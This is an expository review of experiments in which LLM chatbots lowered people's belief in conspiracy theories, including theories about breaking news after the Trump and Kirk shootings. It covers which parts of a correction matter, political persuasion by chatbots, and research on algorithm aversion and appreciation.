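Correcting beliefs about election fraud may not require a conversation. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) found that a large amount of accurate, balanced information durably increased Republicans' belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud. Earlier attempts to increase this belief with facts had failed.

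#### Theories about breaking news

Most of these theories are old, so an LLM has learned from decades of writing about them. It has much less information about a theory that appeared last week. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested LLMs on new theories after a gunman shot and injured Donald Trump in July 2024. The experiment began within days, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives.

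Of the 789 participants, 472 held conspiratorial views about the shooting. These included people whose views an LLM had classified as only "maybe" conspiratorial. Their belief in a cover-up or conspiracy averaged 48.5 out of 100, so this group was less committed than the believers in the other experiments. Half of the participants argued with Google's LLM Gemini 1.5 Pro for at least five rounds. A quarter debated cats and dogs with it, and the rest read a list of 15 facts about the shooting with citations from news organisations.

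The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the irrelevant conversation and by 5.6 points more than the list of facts. The AI used fewer factual arguments than it does against older theories, and more often pointed out how little anyone knew so far, recommended reliable sources, and asked questions such as what evidence would count against the person's suspicions. The dialogue did not increase trust in the official explanation of the shooting, perhaps because there was hardly any official explanation at the time.

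In the debunking group, 32 people quit before the end, compared with 3 in the irrelevant conversation and none among those who read the list of facts. The researchers counted everyone who quit as not having changed their belief. Under less favorable assumptions about those who quit, debunking's advantage over the irrelevant conversation mostly holds, but its advantage over the list becomes uncertain.

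The researchers repeated the experiment in September 2025, about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Among 1,042 people with conspiratorial views, a conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered belief by 7.5 points more than an irrelevant conversation, and by 6.5 points more than a list of facts. In 34 conversations, the AI wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because the killing was more recent than its training data. Excluding these conversations barely changed the immediate effects. But a chatbot that corrects rumours about breaking news could also start them, so it needs access to current information.

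The researchers also tested whether the debunking affected beliefs about later events. Police found a second gunman near Trump two months after the first shooting, and the researchers then surveyed 270 of the original believers. Those who had argued with the AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, 872 believers answered questions about a church shooting in Michigan, and the debunking made no detectable difference to their answers (a fall of 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 2.4). Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower than in the control groups, but after adjustment for who had come back, the difference was 2.3 points and no longer significant. The Michigan result probably deserves more weight than the Trump result, because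 the researchers had published their plan for the Kirk follow-up in advance but not for the Trump one.

The table compares the experiments that reported an effect in points. The sample sizes for 2024 are corrected, but the effects come from the original analysis.

| Theories | Believers | LLM | Extra fall in belief, compared with an irrelevant conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any theory, 2024, first experiment | 748 | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 points |
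| Any theory, 2024, second experiment | 1,346 | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.3 points |
| Any theory, 2026 | 903 | GPT-5.2 | 13.1 points |
| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 points |
| Trump shooting | 472 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 points |
| Kirk assassination | 1,042 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 points |

Models from three companies produced the effect, so it is not specific to GPT-4 Turbo. The effects were smaller for breaking news, which is consistent with an AI being less persuasive when it has less evidence. But the model and the participants' starting beliefs also differed, so the comparison cannot show that the shortage of evidence was the cause.

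### Would it work outside a survey?

These experiments recruited American adults, mostly through companies that pay people to take surveys. Such people may be more open to argument than other believers, but they did not volunteer to have their beliefs challenged. In *Just the Facts*, people signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and relatively few left when they found out. They were better educated than the average American (56% had a degree, versus 36%) and less likely to be Christian, but the effect did not vary reliably with characteristics like these. The 2024 researchers also found an effect of 11 points in a supplementary sample from Lucid, a company whose respondents are less attentive and mostly take commercial surveys.

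None of this covers people who organise their lives around a theory, such as those who attend meetings about it. The 2024 article acknowledges that they might respond differently.

Paying people also hides how hard it is to get believers to talk to a chatbot. The public debunking website that Dollman analysed drew more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months, and most left without finishing a conversation. Of those who finished and shared their data, 68% leaned Democratic, and more had a doctorate than had stopped at high school. Dollman describes them as the population least associated with conspiracy theories. If such people are the main users, even an effective correction will do little good.

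#### Beliefs that fall but do not disappear

Even in the first 2024 experiment, nearly three quarters of the debunking group ended at or above the midpoint. Most of these conversations failed by Chan and Albarracín's stricter standard of eliminating the belief.

By Bayes' rule, a fall from 80 to 64, which takes the odds of the theory from 4 to 1 down to about 1.8 to 1, is the right response to evidence that is a little over twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right nine times in ten should go from 80 to 31 if it calls the theory false without giving any evidence. So if the AI's claims were as accurate as the fact-check suggests, the typical participant lowered their belief too little.

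The effect also tends to be smaller among people who consider their theory most important. In the 2024 experiments, it was 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4) among participants who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. In *Just the Facts*, it was 9.8 points for people who rated their theory very or extremely important and 14.7 for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant.

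#### One conversation against a circle of believers

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked participants whether people close to them had ever said they agreed with the conspiracy theory they discussed with the chatbot. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the eight-minute conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points, a little over half the average effect.

Costello and colleagues found no significant relationship between the size of the effect and the share of a person's close friends and relatives who agree with them, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong relationship. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from 19 points smaller to 6 points larger when all of those friends and relatives agree than when none do.

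The follow-ups are a more direct test, because participants spent the time in between with their usual friends and news. In the first 2024 experiment, the effect was almost unchanged after two months, while in the study of antisemitic theories about half of it remained after one month. Each participant had only one debunking conversation, so it is not yet clear whether a second would restore the lost effect.

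## Which parts of a correction change minds

A debunking dialogue combines facts, arguments, a polite tone, a lot of text, a chance for the believer to reply, and an AI that the researchers have introduced as neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed or altered these features one at a time to see which ones the drop in belief depends on. If belief falls just as far without a feature, a designer can probably leave it out.

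### Eight versions of one conversation

The first experiment randomly assigned 1,290 believers to one of eight versions of a three-round conversation with GPT-4. In the standard version, the AI was instructed to persuade the participant that the theory was unsupported, based on the participant's own reasoning. Participants read beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental. Their average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, a drop of 10.9 points. Each of the other versions changed one thing. The last column of the table gives the share of people who started above 50 and ended below it.

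| Version | What changed | Average fall | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 points | 16.5% |
| Inform only | The AI's instructions asked it to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Short | The AI's instructions asked for the shortest replies that would still persuade | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| Debate | Participants read that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 | 15.0% |
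| Aim disclosed | Participants read that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 14.8% |
| Plainer statement | The statement that participants rated left out their evidence | 13.3 | 19.0% |
| Earlier rating | Participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 | 20.3% |
| No facts | The AI's instructions forbade evidence and reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |

Only the version without facts differed detectably from the standard one.

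In the inform-only version, the AI's instructions were to give accurate information about the evidence, including why particular claims were true or false, with no mention of persuasion. Belief fell as far as before. This is useful for anyone who wants people to accept only the right corrections, because an AI told to describe the evidence can say that the evidence supports a theory, instead of having to argue against the theory even if it is true.

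The short version tests whether long replies wear people down. The AI wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, but the number of factual claims fell only from 26 to 18, so the AI mostly cut other material. Belief fell 2.7 points further than in the standard version, though the difference could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more).

The debate and disclosure versions changed only what participants read beforehand. The AI had the same instructions as in the standard version and presumably stayed just as polite, so the experiment shows that people can change their minds without expecting a friendly chat, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a rude AI. The disclosure result is also fairly uncertain. Belief fell 1.8 points less than in the standard version, with an interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more, so disclosure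 could have removed more than half of the effect.

The remaining two versions tested whether the fall was caused by how the questions were asked. The statement people rate often includes their own evidence. Someone rating "NASA faked the Moon landings, as the waving flag shows" might lower their rating because they stopped believing the part about the flag, even if they still think the landings were fake. But the effect was no smaller when the statement left the evidence out. It also made no detectable difference whether people first rated their belief before or after explaining their evidence.

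Each of these comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect, so each could easily have missed a smaller one. Together they are more informative. The six altered versions that kept the facts averaged 0.6 points more than the standard version, with an interval from 2.1 points less to 3.3 points more. Some of these features may still matter moderately, but it is unlikely that most of them do.

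### What was left without facts

In the no-facts version, the AI had to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but could not use counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other reasoning. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

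Belief fell by 3.8 points when the conversation contained no facts, and even that probably overstates the conversation's effect. The first experiment had no control group, but in the second, belief fell by 1.4 points after an irrelevant conversation. Subtracting 1.4 points from the results with and without facts leaves drops of 9.5 and 2.4 points, so the conversation without facts had about a quarter of the effect. The bare label that Rabb and colleagues tested on antisemitic theories had a similarly small effect.

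People seem to give almost no weight to an AI's disagreement when it comes without facts. Under Bayes' rule, a fall from 82 to 78 is the right response if the AI is only about 1.3 times as likely to call a theory false when it is false as when it is true. Someone who thought the AI was right nine times in ten would use a ratio of nine. The small fall counts against the idea that people in these experiments simply defer to the AI, because the no-facts AI was introduced the same way and disagreed just as openly.

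The experiment doesn't show which missing element mattered most, because the instruction removed facts, citations, logic and alternative explanations all at once. The AI used stories instead, which might themselves have made it less persuasive. The instruction also made the AI less responsive. One participant complained that it "didn't really address my questions", and people's annoyance at this may explain some of the shortfall. "Facts" in the paper's title is therefore shorthand for a specific, reasoned reply to what the person said. The researchers also changed two sentences of the instruction partway through recruitment.

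### A single message

The second experiment tested 903 believers with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Some had the standard conversation, others read a single message from the AI, and the control group had an irrelevant conversation. In both the standard conversation and the single-message condition, the AI first read the participant's theory and reasons, but participants could not reply to the single message.

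Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. After subtracting the control group's change, the single well-aimed message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. The conversation was probably more effective (Costello and colleagues put the chance at 97%).

A single message may do more good in practice than a conversation, because people are more likely to finish it. In the experiment, 0.8% of people assigned to the message dropped out, compared with 5.1% of those assigned to the conversation. The participants were paid, so the gap could be much larger on a public website. Suppose 80% of visitors would read a message and 40% would finish a conversation. If the effects were the same as in the experiment, the message would lower belief by an average of 8.2 points per visitor and the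 conversation by 5.2.

In every version of both experiments, the AI tailored its replies to what the participant believed and why, so a good standard rebuttal might have worked nearly as well. Other evidence on this is mixed. After the Trump shooting, a conversation did better than a list of facts, but accurate information without a conversation was enough to raise Republicans' trust in elections. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial political issues.

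Tailoring an argument to the person could matter more for conspiracy theories than for policies. A good argument for a policy can appeal to people who oppose it for different reasons, but an explanation of why the flag seemed to wave on the Moon is of little use to someone who doubts the landing because of radiation.

### What the AI said when belief fell furthest

Costello and colleagues also examined which kinds of content went with larger changes in belief. GPT-4o, another LLM from OpenAI, rated the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which the researchers grouped into five families. They then estimated how much further belief fell when a message scored one standard deviation higher on one family, holding the other four and the version of the conversation constant.

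| Family | What it includes | Extra fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | Contrary evidence, alternative explanations, flaws in the person's logic | 4.9 points |
| Sources and experts | Named sources, expert consensus, further reading | 3.2 |
| Rapport | Validation, common ground, patience | −0.1 |
| Harms and empathy | Who the belief hurts | −0.8 |
| Stories | Anecdotes, analogies, metaphors | −1.1 |

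The last three are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Nobody randomly assigned these strategies to messages within a version, so the associations may be misleading. The AI has more evidence to offer about the Moon landings than about some other theories. If Moon-landing sceptics were also easier to persuade for some other reason, evidence-rich messages would be associated with larger falls even if the evidence had no effect. Among people who received facts, the average fall varied a lot by theory, from 20.6 points for the Moon landings to about zero for theories about MK Ultra, although only 17 people chose MK Ultra.

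The finding about rapport is better supported, because random assignment did change rapport. The inform-only AI scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport than the standard one, and the short version scored 1.1 lower. Belief fell at least as far with both as with the standard AI, so a designer doesn't need to have the AI say it understands how the person feels.

The conversations don't support putting as many facts as possible into a correction. LLMs extracted about 58,000 factual claims from the AI's messages in the two experiments and sorted them by type. The number of specific empirical claims, such as the temperature that the steel in the World Trade Center reached, did not predict how far belief fell. Ten extra claims of this kind were associated with a difference of at most about one point in either direction. Belief fell somewhat more in conversations with a larger share of logical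 claims, such as the point about how many people would have had to keep a hoax secret (1.5 points more for every 10 percentage points). It fell less in conversations with a larger share of moral and political claims.

These results are also observational, and the researchers developed the categories after the fact. But they are consistent with the results from the short version, in which belief fell at least as far with a third fewer claims. Costello and colleagues suggest that changing minds depends on the right counterevidence rather than the amount of it.

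If evidence is what changes minds, corrections should have less effect on theories that are partly true, because there is less evidence against them. The first experiment shows some signs of this. An AI with web search judged about 70% of the theories to be false or mostly false. Belief in those fell by 13.4 points in the standard version, compared with 11.0 for all theories, so belief in the rest must have fallen much less.

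Participants themselves gave similar explanations. Those whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. These explanations deserve only a little weight, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds. Complaints from participants who didn't change their minds may be more useful to a designer. These participants said that the AI was biased, lacked depth, or gave too little evidence (one wrote, "I wanted their sources").

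### Who changed their minds more

People who trusted AI more changed their minds more. In the pooled data, the effect was 17.4 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation above average and 10.7 points among those one standard deviation below. Trust was not randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause. For example, people who readily agree that they trust new technology may also readily agree with an argument.

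In the second experiment, the effect did not vary reliably with how important people considered their theory or with whether their friends shared it, though both estimates were imprecise.

It is uncertain whether corrections change minds more among people who score high on actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to revise one's beliefs in response to evidence. The only data on this come from 623 participants in the first 2024 experiment, who answered a questionnaire about it 12 days after the conversation. The conversation's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of open-mindedness, but it was still 12.2 points among people one standard deviation below average. A Bayesian analysis found the data about equally likely with and without a relationship. Being persuaded might also lead people to describe themselves as open-minded.

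People who said they had heard many counterarguments before did not move detectably more or less than others. But those who had found earlier counterarguments weak moved less, by 3.5 points per standard deviation. They may be harder to persuade in general, or they may have already heard the AI's best points and dismissed them.

In the second experiment, the effect was 8.3 points larger for women than for men, a statistically significant difference. No such difference appeared in the first experiment or in either of the 2024 experiments, which shows how easy it is to over-interpret a single result of this kind.

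### Political persuasion with the facts withheld

Facts also seem to matter when an AI argues about politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025) in which chatbots tried to win people over to a candidate. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Giving factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success among 27 rhetorical strategies.

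That is a correlation, but Lin and colleagues also tested it experimentally during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Costello and colleagues report that the AI was much less persuasive when it couldn't make factual claims. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which is some further evidence that an AI doesn't have to hide its aim.

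These experiments extend the result from factual beliefs to preferences, but they share some authors with *Just the Facts*, so they are not independent confirmation. The effects are much smaller, perhaps because a preference between candidates depends on many considerations and a few facts can change only some of them.

A much larger study of British political issues by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with nearly 77,000 participants, found instead that the most persuasive strategy was to supply many facts and a lot of evidence. But the most information-dense models also made the most errors, so asking an AI for more facts may produce more false ones. A designer who wants corrections to be accurate would probably do better with a few relevant facts that someone has checked.

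### Asking questions instead

An AI can also try to weaken a belief without offering facts. In "street epistemology", a questioner asks people how they came to their beliefs and how reliable that method is. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* tested some of its techniques on people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory between 6 and 9 out of 10. The researchers left out people at 10 because they wanted participants who had some doubts.

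One group of participants talked to a chatbot that asked for the reasons for their belief and then discussed their reservations. Two other groups reflected without a chatbot, one on their reasons and one on their reservations. Belief fell significantly in all three groups, with no significant differences between them, so the chatbot had no detectable effect beyond that of reflection alone.

The falls are before-and-after differences in ratings, so regression to the mean may explain part of them. *Just the Facts* incidentally provides a better-controlled test of reflection. People who rated their theory before explaining their evidence gave it 82.5 on average, while people in the standard version, who explained first, gave it 80.5. Explaining the evidence for a belief therefore seems to lower it by about 2 points, though the interval includes zero. The two studies asked people to reflect on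 different things, their evidence in one and their doubts in the other, but this result suggests that reflection on its own does little.

A more serious problem with questioning is that it seems to make people less sure of whatever they are thinking about, whether or not it is true. When another group reflected on their reservations about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, their belief in those claims fell about as much as belief in the conspiracy theories did. A chatbot that only asks questions avoids stating false facts, but this method doesn't help people tell a right correction from a wrong one.

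The correction also produced no significant change among participants who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate, or among those most inclined to believe in conspiracies. The researchers suspect that the first group really meant they were confident they were right.

### Leaving the false belief alone

Bypassing means offering true information that supports a better conclusion, without disputing the false belief. For example, if someone avoids the contraceptive pill because they think it causes infertility, a bypassing message might describe how well the pill prevents pregnancy and never mention infertility. Such a message should be less likely to provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them.

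*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence Chatbots to Employ Bypassing and Correction Strategies* (Calabrese, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that combined bypassing with correction of false beliefs about contraception. Compared with the control conditions, it reduced belief in misinformation and made people more willing to recommend contraception. People also found it warmer and more competent than a chatbot that only corrected them, and felt less reactance.

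This supports adding some positive information to a correction, but not dropping the correction. Bypassing alone may be enough if the goal is a particular behaviour, such as using contraception, but it can't help when the false belief is itself the problem. For example, a reviewer who has missed a bug needs to be told about it, even if the rest of the program works well.

### How this compares with other debunking

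The largest overview of debunking methods that don't mostly rely on AI is a meta-analysis by Lukasz Stasielowicz, which Dolan describes. Across 56 samples with 27,996 participants, it found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. The full conversation in the second experiment of *Just the Facts* had an effect of 0.88, more than five times as large.

The real gap is probably smaller. *Just the Facts* included only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so their starting ratings had a standard deviation of only 15 points, and a 13-point effect is large by that measure. If a study of the general public had a standard deviation of 30 points, the same effect would be about 0.44 standard deviations. Studies of the general public also include many people who hardly believe the theory, so their ratings can't fall much.

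Stasielowicz's findings on what works are consistent with the AI experiments. Interventions did better when they checked specific claims, including dates, numbers and quotations, and when they gave an alternative explanation of the event. Ridicule and general lessons in scepticism did worse. Effects were larger when the arguments addressed the belief the researchers measured, as a tailored reply automatically does. However, many of the studies had a high risk of bias or too few participants, and most measured belief only straight after the intervention.

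The effects also varied a lot around the average. Some interventions worked well, while others did nothing or seemed to strengthen conspiracy beliefs, and Stasielowicz warns that a bad intervention can be worse than none.

### A bad draft and a better one

Suppose someone is 80% sure that NASA faked the Moon landings. They point out that the flag moves in the film although there is no air, and that there are no stars in the photographs. An AI might reply like this:

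> I understand why you feel this way, and it's healthy to question authority. But this is a well-known conspiracy theory, and experts agree that the landings happened. These claims must be hurtful to the people who risked their lives for the Apollo programme. Beliefs like this spread like weeds if we don't pull them up.

This reply has rapport, an appeal to empathy, a metaphor and a mention of unnamed experts, but nothing about the flag or the stars. With a few words changed, the AI could send it to someone who believes, correctly, that the CIA secretly gave people LSD.

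A better reply would be:

> The landings were real, and both of the things you noticed have ordinary explanations. A rod along the top of the flag held it out, which is why the top edge looks so straight. The flag swung when the astronauts twisted the pole into the ground, and with no air to slow it down, it kept swinging longer than it would on Earth. The stars are missing because the ground was in bright sunlight, so the cameras needed exposures too short to capture faint stars. You can test this by photographing a floodlit building at night. There is also evidence from outside NASA. In 2021, India's Chandrayaan-2 spacecraft photographed the Apollo 11 landing site from orbit.

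The correction answers both of the person's reasons, replaces each with another explanation, and names a source they have less reason to distrust. It is also fairly short and doesn't try to build rapport. The suggestion about the floodlit building has less experimental support than the rest, since none of these studies tested whether inviting people to check a claim makes a correction more persuasive. The reason to include it is that someone who takes the photograph will find out whether the AI was right.

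## Whether it matters that the corrector is a machine

People may respond differently to the correction about the flag and the stars if they think it came from a historian instead of a chatbot, even though the evidence is the same. Researchers first studied this with numerical forecasts, because they could give everyone the same number, change only its stated source, and measure how much people changed their own estimates. Two of the best-known papers seem to contradict each other. One found that people avoid an algorithm that outperforms them, and the other found that people follow advice from an algorithm more than advice from other people.

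### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer. They read information from real business students' applications, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

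The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and the last skipped this stage. Everyone then made 10 more forecasts, with a dollar paid for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result. Before starting, they had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine all ten payments.

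Relying on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results, including its mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it forecast more accurately than they did.

In two of the other studies, people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it, even though human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The same thing happened when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own work can't be the whole explanation.

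Mistakes seem to reduce people's trust in an algorithm more than their trust in a person. In the first study, people who hadn't seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 for those who had. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

One possible reason is that people expect too much of algorithms. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. Anyone who expects 30 should lose confidence on seeing that result. But the same people also expected to get 17 right themselves, when the real figure was about 2. People who had seen the model's results still expected more exact answers, on average, from the model (15) than from themselves (9), but they were less willing to bet on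 it.

Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That could explain why the same mistake counts more heavily against a model, since a person might not repeat it and a fixed formula will. It was a poor reason to bet on a human in this study, because nobody got feedback during the ten paid forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory and did not test whether beliefs about learning caused people's choices.

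The finding matters for any AI system that corrects the same people every day. A reviewer who works with an AI critic for a month will see it make mistakes and may start rejecting its corrections, even if the critic is still right more often than the reviewer.

### Letting people adjust the advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a way to reduce this reluctance. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they asked people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. They told everyone that a statistical model was available and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. People again chose between the model's forecasts and their own, but some could change the model's forecasts a little if they chose it.

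| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | | 68% |

How much control people had over the model's forecasts hardly mattered, as long as they had some. People allowed to adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 5 on average, and those allowed up to 2 moved them by 1.3. The groups that could adjust made more accurate forecasts than the group that could not, because more of their members used the model.

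A third study tested whether people would keep using the model after learning how accurate it had been. After a first round of ten forecasts and a report of their average error, more than 80% of people in every group chose to use the model in some way for the second round. Those who could adjust its forecasts in the first round were more willing to use them unaltered in the second (30%, compared with 12% of those who could not). Part of that gap may have another cause, since people who could not adjust the forecasts made none of their own, so they never saw how bad theirs would have been.

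Being able to adjust advice makes people more willing to use it, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In a further study of 2,014 people, some could use a model's forecasts and others could use a past participant's. The researchers told everyone that their source was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the model from 46% to 69%, and use of the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. These results also complicate the idea of algorithm aversion, because people were about twice as likely to use the model even though the stated average error was the same for both sources.

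A designer can use this for numerical corrections, such as a revised estimate of a bug's severity. A yes-or-no correction can't be adjusted by two percentiles, but a reviewer could perhaps accept part of it, for example by agreeing that there is a bug but rejecting the proposed fix. None of these studies tested that.

Letting people adjust a model's forecast is a way to get them to use it, which is different from helping them judge it. Someone who can change a forecast by only 2 percentiles can barely correct a bad one. Even people who can change it freely may not be an independent check once they have seen it. In the first study, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own ended up an average of 8 percentiles from it, compared with 19 for people who had to take or leave the model and made their own forecasts without seeing it.

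### Preferring an algorithm to other people

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared an algorithm with other people as a source of advice. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, described as coming from either an algorithm or the average guess of earlier participants, and guessed again. The estimate was an average of earlier guesses, which is a simple algorithm, so both descriptions were true. The man weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was nearly perfect.

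The weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance people moved from their first guess toward the advice, was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore go up to 152 if the advice came from the algorithm and to 149 if it came from other people. Similar gaps appeared in later experiments, including one in which participants predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a potential date.

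| Task | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" | Weight of the same advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart position of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How a stranger would rate a date | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight of the same man, university sample | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision making, and asked them to predict the result. Contrary to what happened, they predicted on average that people would give the algorithm's advice 0.14 less weight than advice from other people.

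People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely on algorithms too little. In another experiment, 671 people got advice from either one randomly chosen participant or an algorithm that combined the guesses of 314. The best policy is to give one other person's guess a weight of about 0.5 and the average of 314 guesses a weight of nearly 1. People gave the single person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they preferred the algorithm but also underrelied on it more.

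### Why the two results differ

The biggest difference is that Logg and colleagues never showed people how the algorithm had performed. Dietvorst and colleagues also had groups who weren't shown this, and they chose the model at least as often as the human. So the two papers mostly agree about people who haven't seen an algorithm err. They don't settle how people respond in every case after seeing one err. Logg and colleagues mention older research on logic problems in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it make mistakes.

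People also favour their own judgement over other people's. Logg and colleagues repeated part of the airline study and let people base their pay on either the algorithm or a human. When the human was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own judgement. Their confidence in the algorithm was the same in both cases. Someone being corrected has to choose between the correction and their own judgement, so the 66% figure is more relevant.

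How much people rely on advice also depends on their expertise. In another experiment, 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public estimated the man's weight and made three forecasts, such as whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016. The public again relied more on advice when it came from an algorithm. The professionals relied little on any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. Ignoring the advice wasn't always a mistake, since one piece of it put the chance of sanctions over a cyberattack at 12%, and the sanctions were imposed before the deadline. But a company that hires experts to review an AI's work should expect some of them to reject good corrections, whatever the source.

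Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another suggestion, from Castel and colleagues, that people accept algorithms when deciding for others and avoid them when deciding for themselves. These two papers don't fit that pattern well. Guessing a man's weight is hardly a decision for someone else, and the admissions task, where people turned away from the algorithm, is closer to one. Real stakes can't explain the difference either, because participants in both papers could win money for accurate answers.

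MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Jackson Lu and seven co-authors, which combined 163 studies and more than 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 situations. They found that people prefer AI only when they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require treating someone as an individual. Detecting fraud and sorting large datasets meet both conditions, while therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis tend not to. When either condition fails, people prefer a human by about half a standard deviation on average.

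The meta-analysis also found that AI does better when researchers ask about attitudes than when they observe behaviour. A survey in which users say they would welcome corrections from an AI may therefore overstate how many will accept them.

On this evidence, people readily take an algorithm's advice on impersonal questions with a right answer, at least until they see it fail, but are warier when the question is about them. Neither aversion nor appreciation is therefore their general attitude to machines. This suggests that people will be receptive to most corrections of fact, but perhaps not to corrections about their own health. However, the studies mostly concern choices and ratings, and a chatbot that argues its case gives people much more to judge than a label identifying the source.

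### The same argument from an "AI" or a human

If the AI in the 2024 conspiracy experiments persuaded people because it seemed neutral, the same conversation should be less persuasive when people think they are talking to a human.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), tested this with 955 people. 506 people described a conspiracy theory, and 449 described another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Each person then exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Separately, they varied whether the AI had instructions to write like a human.

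Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and belief in the other claims by about 5. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that neither had any effect.

The weak point is that "expert" doesn't necessarily mean a human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people told they were talking to an expert wrote as if they had talked to a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5%, compared with 42.7%), but the result held when every dropout was counted as not having changed their mind.

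Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected the AI label to be an advantage because people would be less defensive with a machine, worry less about losing face, and see it as more neutral. They recruited 554 British and American adults with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. The LLM Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the theory for three rounds or, in a control group, talked about the fire department.

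To make the human label believable, the researchers told people they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and supplied a backstory. They also delayed the replies, added spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

| What people believed | People | Average change in belief | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were arguing with an AI | 185 | −7.1 points | 12% |
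| They were arguing with a human | 182 | −12.9 | 18% |
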